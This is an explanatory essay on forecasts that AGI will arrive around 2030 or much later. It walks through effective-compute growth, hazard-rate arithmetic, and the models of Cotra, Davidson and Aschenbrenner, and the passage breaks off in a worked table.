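# The argument that AGI arrives by about 2030 or much later

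## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do almost all cognitive tasks as well as humans or better. Forecasters' estimates of when it will arrive run from the next year or two to the second half of the century. According to one argument, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is unusually high until about 2030 and lower afterwards, so the wait could be long if it has not arrived by then. For more than a decade, AI companies have multiplied the computing power behind their systems several-fold each year, and the systems have improved along with it. Around 2030, the companies will probably run short of the money, chips and electricity needed to keep up that rate of growth.

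Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this reasoning widely known in 2024 with Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Benjamin Todd set out a fuller version in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he wrote for a non-profit that gives career advice, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. Effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in method) drives AI progress.
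2. Effective compute now grows several-fold a year.
3. Money, chips and electricity cannot sustain that rate much past 2030, unless AI has by then become capable enough to pay for its own expansion.
4. The growth of research staff and of algorithmic efficiency slows at about the same time, partly because the growth of compute does.

Conclusion: the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before, is high now and falls after about 2030.

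The scaling window is the period in which effective compute can keep growing several-fold a year. 80,000 Hours expects it to close between 2028 and 2032, with growth tapering over several years, though a sudden stall is also possible.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and experiment on them. Analysts count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

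Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The total covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, most of it from the internet. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developers adjust it towards whatever produced correct ones. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, while pretraining has grown somewhat more slowly than before. A slowdown in one kind of training may therefore not show up in the total.

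A compute stock is all the AI computing power that a company, or the world, has installed at a given time. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia processor, as a yardstick for other chips. Running that many H100s would take over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

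80,000 Hours estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows 3x a year and the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4x, because developers have put a rising share of their chips into single runs. That share cannot pass 100%, so training compute must eventually grow no faster than the stock, even if nothing else slows it. The world is some way from that limit. In one of Todd's worked examples, a $10 billion run uses 6% of the world's AI chips for four months. Any one company is closer to the limit, since no company owns all the chips.

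Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given level of performance needs. If matching some model took 10²⁵ FLOP two years ago and takes 10²⁴ now, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. 80,000 Hours puts the general trend at tenfold every two years, or slightly more than 3x a year. The evidence for this figure is weaker than the evidence for training compute. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness cites two estimates of about 3x a year, one for image recognition between 2012 and 2021 and one for language models between 2012 and 2023. The language model estimate has wider error bars, and it misses some recent gains because the leading companies have stopped publishing their efficiency improvements.

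Effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If a developer has four times as much compute as a year ago, and each FLOP now does the work that three did, the developer can train a model that would have needed twelve times last year's compute with last year's methods. 80,000 Hours multiplies 4x compute by 3x efficiency in this way to get 12x effective compute a year. Using Epoch AI's figure of 5x for training compute would give 15x.

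Over five years, 4x growth a year multiplies compute by 1,024 and 3x growth a year multiplies efficiency by 243, so effective compute rises about 250,000-fold. That is close to the 80,000 Hours projection that by around 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The increase in effective compute from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4 was about as large. GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, while GPT-4 could outscore most high-school students on college entrance exams.

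Forecasters often count growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. OOMs are logarithmic, so they add when the growth factors multiply. For example, 4x is 0.60 OOM and 3x is 0.48 OOM, so 12x is 1.08 OOM. Aschenbrenner rounds the yearly growth in compute and efficiency to half an OOM each, which gives one OOM a year.

It makes sense to count training compute in tenfold increases because, historically, each one has gone with a steady gain on many tests of ability. Researchers call the underlying pattern a scaling law, though it is empirical and could break. A scaling law usually relates compute to prediction error, which falls by roughly equal steps as compute multiplies by equal factors. It doesn't show how much real-world ability comes with each step, and the argument requires a fair amount.

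If AI progress depends on effective compute, then its speed depends on how many orders of magnitude of effective compute are added each year. At 12x a year, another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 takes about five years. If compute and efficiency each grew only 1.5x a year, effective compute would grow 2.25x a year, and the same jump would take between fifteen and sixteen years.

### Why a constant growth factor is so expensive

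80,000 Hours breaks the 4x annual growth in training compute into 2.5x from higher spending, 1.3x from faster chips and 1.3x from fitting the chips more closely to AI work, which multiply to 4.2x. If spending stayed level, the other two factors would give growth of about 1.7x a year.

For compute to keep growing by the same factor, the cost of training must therefore multiply every year. The yearly growth in cost is the growth in compute divided by the growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. If compute grows 5x a year, cost should grow about 3.4x a year. This is close to the 3.5x a year that Epoch AI finds for training costs, though the underlying trends cover somewhat different years.

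If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows 3.5x a year, a run costs $12 billion after two years, $150 billion after four, and $1.8 trillion after six. After eight years it costs more than $22 trillion, about a fifth of the world's yearly output. Buying the computers costs several times more than using them for a single run. Todd estimates that a $6 billion run needs a cluster worth about $60 billion. Growth at this rate must end soon, even if it's unclear exactly which of these sums is unaffordable. Halving the starting cost would delay each sum by about seven months.

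Supplies of chips and electricity also limit how fast AI computing can grow, and more spending expands them only slowly. AI chip production has grown partly because manufacturers have shifted factory capacity from other products. Once they have shifted most of it, output can grow only as fast as new factories and the machines inside them can be built. Data centres also need power plants, which take years to build.

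Premise 3 has to allow for one exception, which is that AI revenue could keep growing fast enough to pay for much larger clusters. Frontier AI companies now take in around $100 billion a year, and 80,000 Hours reports that this revenue has more than tripled each year for over four years. If that continues, it would approach $10 trillion around 2030. Todd replies that systems earning $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI anyway. The limits in premise 3 therefore apply to an economy that does not yet have AGI or something near it.

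Premise 4 relies on a similar calculation about the number of researchers. Discoveries get harder to find as researchers make more of them, so keeping algorithmic progress constant requires more and more researchers. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. Two more tenfold increases at that pace would bring it to 300,000 in the early 2030s, and other companies are recruiting from the same pool. Headcount is a crude measure, as 80,000 Hours concedes, because it includes people who sell products or do unrelated research. Slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test new methods by running experiments, and the number they can run would grow more slowly too.

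### Yearly probability and hazard rate

The conclusion is about a hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a particular year given that it has not arrived before. This differs from the yearly probability, which is the chance, judged from today, that AGI arrives in that year. If p is the yearly probability and P is the chance that AGI arrives in some earlier year, the hazard rate is p / (1 − P).

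Two hypothetical forecasters both put the hazard rate at 10% a year from 2027 to 2030. One keeps it at 10% forever, while the other accepts the argument and lowers it to 3% from 2031.

| Year | Constant hazard rate | Yearly probability | Falling hazard rate | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10.0% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 9.0% | 10% | 9.0% |
| 2029 | 10% | 8.1% | 10% | 8.1% |
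| 2030 | 10% | 7.3% | 10% | 7.3% |
| 2031 | 10% | 6.6% | 3% | 2.0% |
| 2032 | 10% | 5.9% | 3% | 1.9% |

The yearly probability falls in both cases, because even with a constant hazard rate, AGI may already have arrived before a given later year. The sign that a forecaster accepts the argument is the sharp drop from 7.3% in 2030 to 2.0% in 2031, not a downward slope alone. With a constant hazard rate, the probability falls only from 7.3% to 6.6% between those years.

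Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* uses a constant hazard rate as its basic model. As Epoch AI explains, the model treats each calendar year as one trial at building AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. The forecast hazard rate still falls over time, because a forecaster who does not know the constant should lower her estimate of it after each year without AGI. Anyone who accepts the four premises expects an additional fall for physical and financial reasons.

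The falling hazard rate in the table produces a single early peak followed by a long, low tail, although the phrase "by 2030 or much later" may suggest a bimodal distribution, one with two separate peaks. To get a second peak, the forecaster would have to expect the hazard rate to rise again, perhaps because she thinks a different scientific approach will mature in the 2040s. None of the four premises gives her a reason to expect that. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord surveys published forecasts, including an illustrative one by Todd, and repeatedly finds one peak and a long right tail.

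### A conditional claim

The argument does not imply that AGI will come by 2030. The forecaster in the example above accepts it and gives AGI a 34% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Her most likely single year is 2027, but her median, the year by which the chance passes one half, is 2039. Her colleague with the constant hazard rate has a median of 2033, so accepting the argument makes her median six years later.

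People with "short timelines" expect AGI within a few years, and people with "long timelines" expect it to take much longer, though by now that often means only ten or twenty years. Both can accept the argument. A hazard rate of 25% a year inside the scaling window gives AGI a 68% chance of arriving in the four years to 2030, while a rate of 2% gives it an 8% chance. People who hold either view can cut their rate by the same proportion once the window closes. They disagree about how much effective compute AGI takes, which the premises don't specify. Aschenbrenner, whose own timelines are short, accepts in Situational Awareness that people can reasonably disagree about the median, but he thinks they should still agree that the most likely single year falls around the end of this decade.

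They also have to refer to the same event. Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. 80,000 Hours defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, but Todd's claim that the yearly chance will fall is about "AI capable of contributing to AI research". AI already contributes in a loose sense. Todd cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive. His claim only makes sense if the contribution is much larger, enough to keep progress going after growth in money, chips and staff has slowed.

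## Forecasts before 2024 that capped spending on AI training

Forecasters built an end to the AI spending boom into their models some years before Aschenbrenner's essay. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did so in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, would arrive. She pictured a system that could do almost every task a remote worker does, so her TAI is close to AGI.

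### Required compute and affordable compute

For each future year, Cotra compared the compute needed to train a transformative model with the compute that the biggest spender could afford. Training becomes possible in year Y when

R ≤ S(Y) × C(Y) × E(Y)

where R is the FLOP that the run would need with 2020 methods, S is the money spent on the largest run, C is the FLOP that a dollar buys, and E is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. Cotra put most of her uncertainty into R. The probability of TAI by a given year is roughly the share of her distribution for R that lies below the product on the right.

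Cotra used "biological anchors" to estimate R, the computation needed for training. She put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then raised that tenfold, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. A model of that size would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Evidence available in 2020 suggested it would need about 10¹³ training examples. If each example lasts one second, her estimate for the whole run centres on 10³⁰ FLOP, and it rises in proportion to the length of the examples. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while learning to carry out research might take examples that last months. Cotra gave short, medium and long examples weights of 20%, 30% and 15%.

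She divided the remaining probability among other comparisons. She gave 5% to the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and 10% to a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Another 10% went to all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took a few times 10²³ FLOP, less than a 10¹⁷th of that amount. The last 10% covers the possibility that none of these would work.

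### The cap at 1% of GDP

Cotra guessed that the most expensive training runs of 2020 had cost between $2 million and $8 million. She expected a $1 billion run in 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that until it reached a cap. She estimated from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. She thought transformative AI would be worth more than either, so she allowed 1% a year for five years. She also assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, which capped the final run at 1% of one year's GDP in the largest economy. After reaching the cap, spending would grow only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year.

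With US GDP at about $21 trillion in 2020, the doubling curve reaches this cap around 2042, when a single run would cost about $400 billion. Cotra drew smooth curves, so growth slows gradually in her model, while the table uses straight lines. The table starts from a $5 million run in 2020 and uses her assumption that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. It also assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, within her range of two to three years.

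| Period | Growth in spending per year | Growth in effective compute per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 2.9x | 5.0x | 0.70 |
| 2025 to about 2042 | 1.4x | 2.5x | 0.39 |
| After the cap | 1.03x | 1.8x | 0.25 |

If each order of magnitude is about equally likely to be the one that suffices, the yearly probability follows the last column. The cap then cuts that probability by about a third. A bigger drop comes in 2025, after developers have finished the easy increase in spending, from millions of dollars to a billion.

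Cotra's actual forecast changes more gradually, because she thought the OOMs just above 2020's models were unlikely to be enough. According to Epoch AI, her model gives TAI an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability rises by 0.8 percentage points a year in the 2020s, about 2 points a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.6 points a year after 2050. Over the same periods, the average hazard rate rises from 0.8% to 2.7%, then falls to 1.7%. The spending cap explains only part of that fall, since Cotra also set ceilings on how far chips and algorithms could improve. Her results also varied widely with her inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* lists her best guess for 2036 as 18%, between a conservative 2% and an aggressive 45%.

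The 2020 report therefore includes premise 1, that effective compute drives progress. It assumes premise 2, growth of several-fold a year, only until 2025. It applies premise 3 only to money, and puts the limit in the 2040s. The three factors on the right of the report's inequality include no separate term for chip factories or power stations. Premise 4 is missing because the report models algorithmic efficiency as following its own trend up to its own ceiling, regardless of spending or the number of researchers.

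### Davidson's trials

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, wanted a forecast that needed no estimate of R. In the year-by-year trials of his 2021 report, suppose that the first trial had a chance f of success and that n trials have failed. The chance of success within the next m trials is then

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Davidson counts from 1956, when AI became a research field, and his central value for f, the chance of AGI in the first year, is 1 in 300. By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

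He also tried defining trials by the inputs to research, in one version counting every 1% increase in the compute used to develop AI as a trial. A year in which compute grows 4x contains 139 trials, because 1.01 multiplied by itself 139 times is about 4. If spending grows only with GDP and chips keep improving at Cotra's rate, compute grows 1.36x and the year contains 31 trials. At an illustrative 1-in-5,000 chance per trial, the hazard rate is 2.7% in the fast year and 0.6% in the slow one. The rate falls because developers get through fewer trials, even if AI research becomes no harder.

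Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8% across his definitions, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. His central estimate is well below Cotra's best guess for the same year, mainly because Davidson set aside the evidence about how capable current systems are and how much compute a brain uses.

Counting compute increases as trials turns premise 1 into an exact rule, in which equal proportional increases bring equal chances. The forecaster must supply premises 2 and 3 herself by choosing a path for compute. If that path flattens, as Cotra's does, the early peak follows. Davidson's researcher-based trials apply the same rule to the workforce, which is half of premise 4, but he treats compute and workforce as alternative inputs, while premise 4 has them slowing down together.

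### Cotra's 2022 update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, from the roughly 15% she would have given in 2020, the year of the draft report. She also moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

| Period | Cumulative chance at the end | Yearly probability | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
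| 2026 to 2030 | 15% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 35% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 50% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 60% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Her most important reason was that she no longer thought the first transformative system would have to automate science in general. Automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then do the rest. If human researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, and AI tools then made them ten times faster, they would need only one year. AI research also looked easier to automate than other sciences, since there is a great deal of code to train on and models can learn to write it from short examples.

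She also corrected her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar, which had been nearly ten times too low. At the growth rates in the first table, that correction alone makes every date after 2025 about two and a half years earlier. A smaller reason for her earlier forecast was that deep learning had kept scaling when it might have stalled. In the other direction, she was surprised at how little money anyone was making from language models, four months before ChatGPT came out.

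One commenter objected that Cotra's numbers implied a 3.75% chance of TAI per year up to 2040 and 1% per year after it, which seemed too steep a fall. Cotra replied that her numbers might shift on reflection but that the shape could well be right. Developers could raise spending quickly because it had started low, but she called the boom "pretty unsustainable if it doesn't lead to TAI". She argued that by the 2040s or 2050s a training run would cost tens of billions of dollars, and developers would find it hard to keep multiplying that sum. Inputs would then grow more slowly, and so would the probability of TAI.

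That reply contains most of the modern argument in three sentences, but with a date 10 to 20 years later. The reader accepted the reasoning but objected to the shape of the forecast, and I think the objection has aged well. A forecast should drop sharply at 2040 only if the forecaster is confident that growth will slow right around then. If she is unsure when it will slow, she should average over the possible dates, which makes the drop gradual. Another commenter wondered whether compute trends might reach their limits before 2026, which would have made the peak almost immediate.

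Cotra's 2022 post has premises 1 to 3, with money still the only limit, and the beginnings of premise 4. She now thought a good model should make progress in chips and algorithms depend on how much companies invest in research. But she considered only how this would speed up progress. Profitable AI products would attract more investment, and progress would beat the old trend.

### Shulman and Davidson in 2023

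Cotra credited several of these changes to conversations with the researcher Carl Shulman. In June 2023, Shulman argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that spending on AI chips was growing far faster than the economy and could do so only for a limited time. Forecasters should therefore, he argued, put a disproportionate share of the probability of AGI into the years of rapid scale-up. His argument includes premises 1 to 3 and the conclusion. He also spent much of the interview on the main way premise 3 could fail, which is that AI systems might take over enough AI research to speed up their own improvement.

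The same year, Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* added the connection that Cotra had wanted. It kept her comparison of required and affordable compute but replaced the steady trends for chips and algorithms with a model in which both depend on research spending, and each further improvement takes more research than the one before. Slower growth in spending then slows algorithmic progress, which is much of premise 4.

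Davidson also listed physical limits that Cotra's version lacked. Developers had been raising the share of the world's chips they used for training, which he wrote "can only go on for so long!" Chip production is hard to expand because the supply chain is complex, and new researchers may need years before they can contribute at the frontier. He thought such limits would matter most if AGI turned out to be hard to build.

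Davidson's main result still points towards earlier AGI. In the model, spending accelerates as AI becomes more useful, and AI systems do a growing part of the research. These changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson nevertheless thought AGI unlikely by 2030, because his median guess for R was 10³⁶ FLOP. So by 2023 one model included some version of all four premises, but Davidson expected the decisive growth to come in the 2030s and 2040s.

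### What has happened to the assumptions

Scott Alexander compared these forecasts with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of compute. They left out the length of training runs, which has grown. They were furthest off on algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% they expected. In the Epoch AI data Crox used, compute grew 3.6x a year and efficiency 3.0x, a combined 10.7x a year.

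Compute grows 3.8x a year up to 2025 on the path in the first table, so the forecast was nearly right about compute. Over five years, efficiency improves about 4x if it grows 1.3x a year and 243x if it grows 3x a year. The difference is about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or more than four years of growth at the table's post-2025 rate.

Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers cannot directly optimise the cost of a system that nobody has built. Alexander explains the error by arguing that AlexNet's task was already easy, and that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more is left to discover. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on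 any other. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030.

Other forecasters erred much further in the same direction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) estimated some of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their median inputs put TAI at around 2090, half a century later than Cotra's own median that year.

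Cotra's cap remains untested, since no training run has cost anything close to 1% of US GDP, but spending is approaching it faster than she expected. She forecast that growth would slow to 1.4x a year after 2025. If training costs instead keep growing at the 3.5x a year that Epoch AI measures, they would rise from $1 billion for a run in 2025 to her cap in about 2030, twelve years earlier than she forecast. The later argument uses this date.

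Money may run short before then. Cotra's cap allows a final run of almost $300 billion in 2030, and she assumed the whole project would cost five times that. By Todd's ratio, a cluster costs ten times as much as a run, so the computers alone would cost nearly $3 trillion, about a tenth of annual US output.

Faster algorithmic progress also makes the cap matter less. If spending grows 3.5x a year, chips improve 1.3x and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x, effective compute grows by 1.14 OOMs a year. If spending then hits the cap but efficiency keeps improving 3x a year, effective compute still grows by 0.61 OOMs a year, and the yearly probability falls by a little under half. If efficiency growth also slows to 1.5x, effective compute grows by 0.31 OOMs a year and the probability falls by almost three quarters. Cotra could leave out premise 4 in 2020 because she expected algorithms to contribute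 so little. At the rates seen since, much of the predicted fall depends on premise 4.

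## Aschenbrenner's 2024 statement and the arithmetic behind it

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection" but found the essays a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling each other. By then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to profit if investors came to share his expectations. His arithmetic is simple enough for readers to check themselves.

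Most of the series concerns security, competition with China and what happens after AGI. The argument about 2030 takes up about two pages at the end of the first essay, under a heading that ends "It's this decade or bust".

### Spreading uncertainty over OOMs

Aschenbrenner writes that he used to doubt short timelines. Concentrating the probability of AGI in the present decade seemed to him like the common mistake of thinking one's own time is special. Since nobody knew what AGI would take, he thought forecasters should spread the probability over many years.

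Aschenbrenner once spread his probability of AGI over years, but changed his mind. He argues that because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI takes, forecasters should spread their probability over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which the world does not pass through at a steady rate. Situational Awareness estimates about five OOMs in the four years after GPT-4 and more than ten over the 2020s. Moore's law, the long-run trend of cheaper and denser computer chips, gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade at its fastest. At that pace, ten OOMs would take between 67 and 100 years.

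Suppose a forecaster in 2020 spreads her probability for AGI's arrival evenly over the next fifty years. She puts 20% of it in the 2020s. Her colleague spreads his evenly over the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute growth he expects in the same period. He expects ten in the 2020s and then 0.35 a year, or fourteen more by 2070, so he puts 42% of his probability in the 2020s. His only special assumption about the decade is how fast effective compute will grow.

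Spreading his probability evenly over OOMs makes more sense than spreading it over individual FLOP because, in the scaling laws, equal multiples of compute have brought roughly equal gains. An even spread over FLOP would also give an absurd result. If AGI might take up to 10¹² times today's effective compute, and every FLOP in that range were equally likely to be the last one required, 90% of the probability would fall in the final OOM. The case for OOMs depends on the pattern in the scaling laws holding, and a forecaster who thinks AGI mostly awaits a new idea may have good reason to spread probability over years instead.

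Aschenbrenner then gives a reason why each source of growth must slow.

Spending a million dollars on one model used to seem outrageous, and by 2030 companies will probably have clusters (single installations of linked chips) that cost $100 billion or $1 trillion. He thinks that is about as much as big companies or national economies can afford. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, which he puts at 2% a year, or less than a tenth of an OOM per decade.

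Chips have improved faster than Moore's law because designers have specialised them for AI. Developers moved from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, which manufacturers then adapted to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Developers also switched from 64- or 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which lets a chip do more operations at once. Each of these changes can happen only once. Aschenbrenner expects fully specialised chips by the end of the decade, with little left to gain beyond the ordinary improvement in manufacturing.

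His case on algorithms is weaker. He expects progress to slow, though not to hit a hard limit, because the money and talent going into AI research cannot keep multiplying once most able scientists and engineers already work on it. He calls this his most uncertain prediction and says it accounts for most of his uncertainty about the 2030s.

He describes progress after this decade as "multiples slower", and whether that holds depends mainly on algorithms. Ordinary chip improvement adds 0.10 to 0.15 OOMs a year and spending adds about 0.01. If gains from algorithmic efficiency fall from 0.5 OOMs a year to 0.25, the total is about 0.4, or two fifths of the present rate. If they continue at 0.5, the total is more than 0.6, which is slower than the present rate but not multiples slower.

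Aschenbrenner's measure of effective compute leaves out "unhobbling", his term for changes that make an existing model more useful without improving its underlying network, such as letting it reason step by step or use other software. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the basic version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The released version reached 20%, and versions with better tools and further training reached nearly 40%. He thinks the gains from unhobbling are about as large as those from compute or from algorithmic efficiency, though he doesn't convert them into OOMs, and he suspects that they too are finite. If so, counting only effective compute understates both the current rate of progress and how much that rate will later fall.

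### The clusters he projected

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, also estimated what the trend would cost if it continued. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 and multiplied its computing power by ten every two years. The last column gives his projection of all AI investment worldwide for each year.

| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power | World AI investment |
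|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

Aschenbrenner starts from an outside estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100. That is equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. At $25,000 per H100, and with chips making up half the cost of a cluster, the cluster would cost $500 million. He allows one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking, so a cluster of 100 million would draw 100 GW. Over a year it would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of what the United States generates.

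The cost in the bottom row doesn't quite follow from his inputs. At 2022 prices, 10,000 times the computing power would cost $5 trillion. He suggests in his appendix that performance per dollar improves by 35% a year, which over eight years divides the bill by 11 and leaves about $450 billion. He says the same 35% yields the $1 trillion figure, although he also expects extra costs once developers have to build their own power plants, and he describes all these numbers as very rough. The mismatch makes little difference to the argument, because costs rising this quickly double in less than a year.

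Aschenbrenner's figures are cluster costs, whereas Cotra's 2020 cap applied to a single training run. By Todd's ten-to-one ratio of cluster cost to run cost, a $1 trillion cluster would be used for runs costing about $100 billion. Cotra would have allowed almost $300 billion for a run in 2030. Aschenbrenner's limit is therefore tighter, mainly because he counts the cost of the whole cluster.

He uses historical comparisons to defend the trend up to about $1 trillion of investment a year, which he estimates is 3% of US GDP. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at 0.4%, but British investors in the 1840s put about 40% of one year's GDP into railways over a decade, or some 4% a year. The $8 trillion in the last row would be about a quarter of US GDP, far more than any of his precedents for a single technology. The AI chips in the same row would use as much electricity as the whole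 country now generates, and making them would take four times the current output of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. He says that investment above $10 trillion a year would start to look plausible if AGI had greatly raised economic growth. He also cites China, which has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades. That share would be $11 trillion a year in an economy the size of America's, but it covers all of the country's investment.

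Aschenbrenner expected electricity to run short before chips did. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* projects that training clusters will reach 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, the size he expected in 2028. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a cluster with a tenth of the power has more than a tenth of the computing power. Even a tenfold reduction in compute would remove only one of the ten or more orders of magnitude he expects this decade.

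### The central relation

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review published on a personal website, Dubach calls counting orders of magnitude (OOMs) Aschenbrenner's "signature analytical move". Aschenbrenner counts them but leaves readers to supply the probabilities. Combining the counts with probabilities takes a little algebra.

Choose a starting date. Let X be the number of OOMs of effective compute, beyond the level on that date, that AGI takes. Nobody knows X, so a forecaster has a probability distribution for it. Write f(x) for the probability that she assigns per OOM at a distance of x OOMs, and F(x) for the total probability that X is no more than x. Let E(t) be the number of OOMs gained by time t. AGI has arrived by time t if X is no more than E(t), so

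chance of AGI by time t = F(E(t))

In a year when effective compute gains ΔE, the chance rises by the probability that lies within that stretch of OOMs:

yearly probability ≈ f(E) × ΔE

The yearly probability is the probability per OOM multiplied by the OOMs gained that year. The relation is exact if f is constant over the stretch, and a good approximation if it changes slowly. Dividing by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived gives the hazard rate:

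hazard rate ≈ f(E) / (1 − F(E)) × ΔE

A forecaster estimates ΔE from company budgets, chip factories and power plants, and she can be fairly confident about next year's value. Her estimate of f depends on how far she thinks current systems are from AGI, and well-informed people can disagree widely about that.

Suppose effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in one year and 0.35 in the next. The second year starts from almost the same level of effective compute, so f, the forecaster's probability of AGI per OOM, has usually changed little. The yearly probability therefore falls by about two thirds, whether the forecaster is an optimist or a pessimist. Over a longer period f matters again, because it may be higher or lower at later OOMs.

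The relation simplifies by treating X as fixed. If researchers need calendar time to find the right methods, X shrinks as they work, even in a year when compute barely grows. Effective compute includes some of this progress as algorithmic efficiency, but it leaves out discoveries that enable abilities no amount of compute would have produced before.

### A worked example

A forecaster who spreads her probability of AGI evenly over the next 12 OOMs, starting at the beginning of 2027, gives each OOM 1/12, or 8.3%. Twelve OOMs are a little more than two jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so she thinks AGI could be anything from imminent to very remote.

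Effective compute grows 12x a year, or 1.08 OOMs, until the end of 2030. At 8.3% per OOM, she therefore gives AGI a probability of 1.08 × 8.3%, or 9.0%, in each of the first four years. Over those four years, effective compute grows by 4.3 OOMs and the probabilities add up to 36%. From 2031, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow only 1.5x a year, which makes 2.25x together, or 0.35 OOMs, so she assigns 0.35 × 8.3%, or 2.9%, to each year.

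The hazard rate in 2030 is 12.3%, which is the 9.0% chance that AGI arrives that year divided by the 73% chance that it has not arrived earlier. In 2031 the rate falls to 4.6%, or 2.9% divided by 64%. The table compares this stall with a taper in which growth falls by equal steps from 1.08 OOMs in 2028 to 0.35 in 2034.

| Year | OOMs, stall | Yearly probability | Hazard rate | OOMs, taper | Yearly probability | Hazard rate |
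|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.08 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 1.08 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2028 | 1.08 | 9.0% | 9.9% | 1.08 | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| 2029 | 1.08 | 9.0% | 11.0% | 0.96 | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| 2030 | 1.08 | 9.0% | 12.3% | 0.84 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 2031 | 0.35 | 2.9% | 4.6% | 0.72 | 6.0% | 8.9% |
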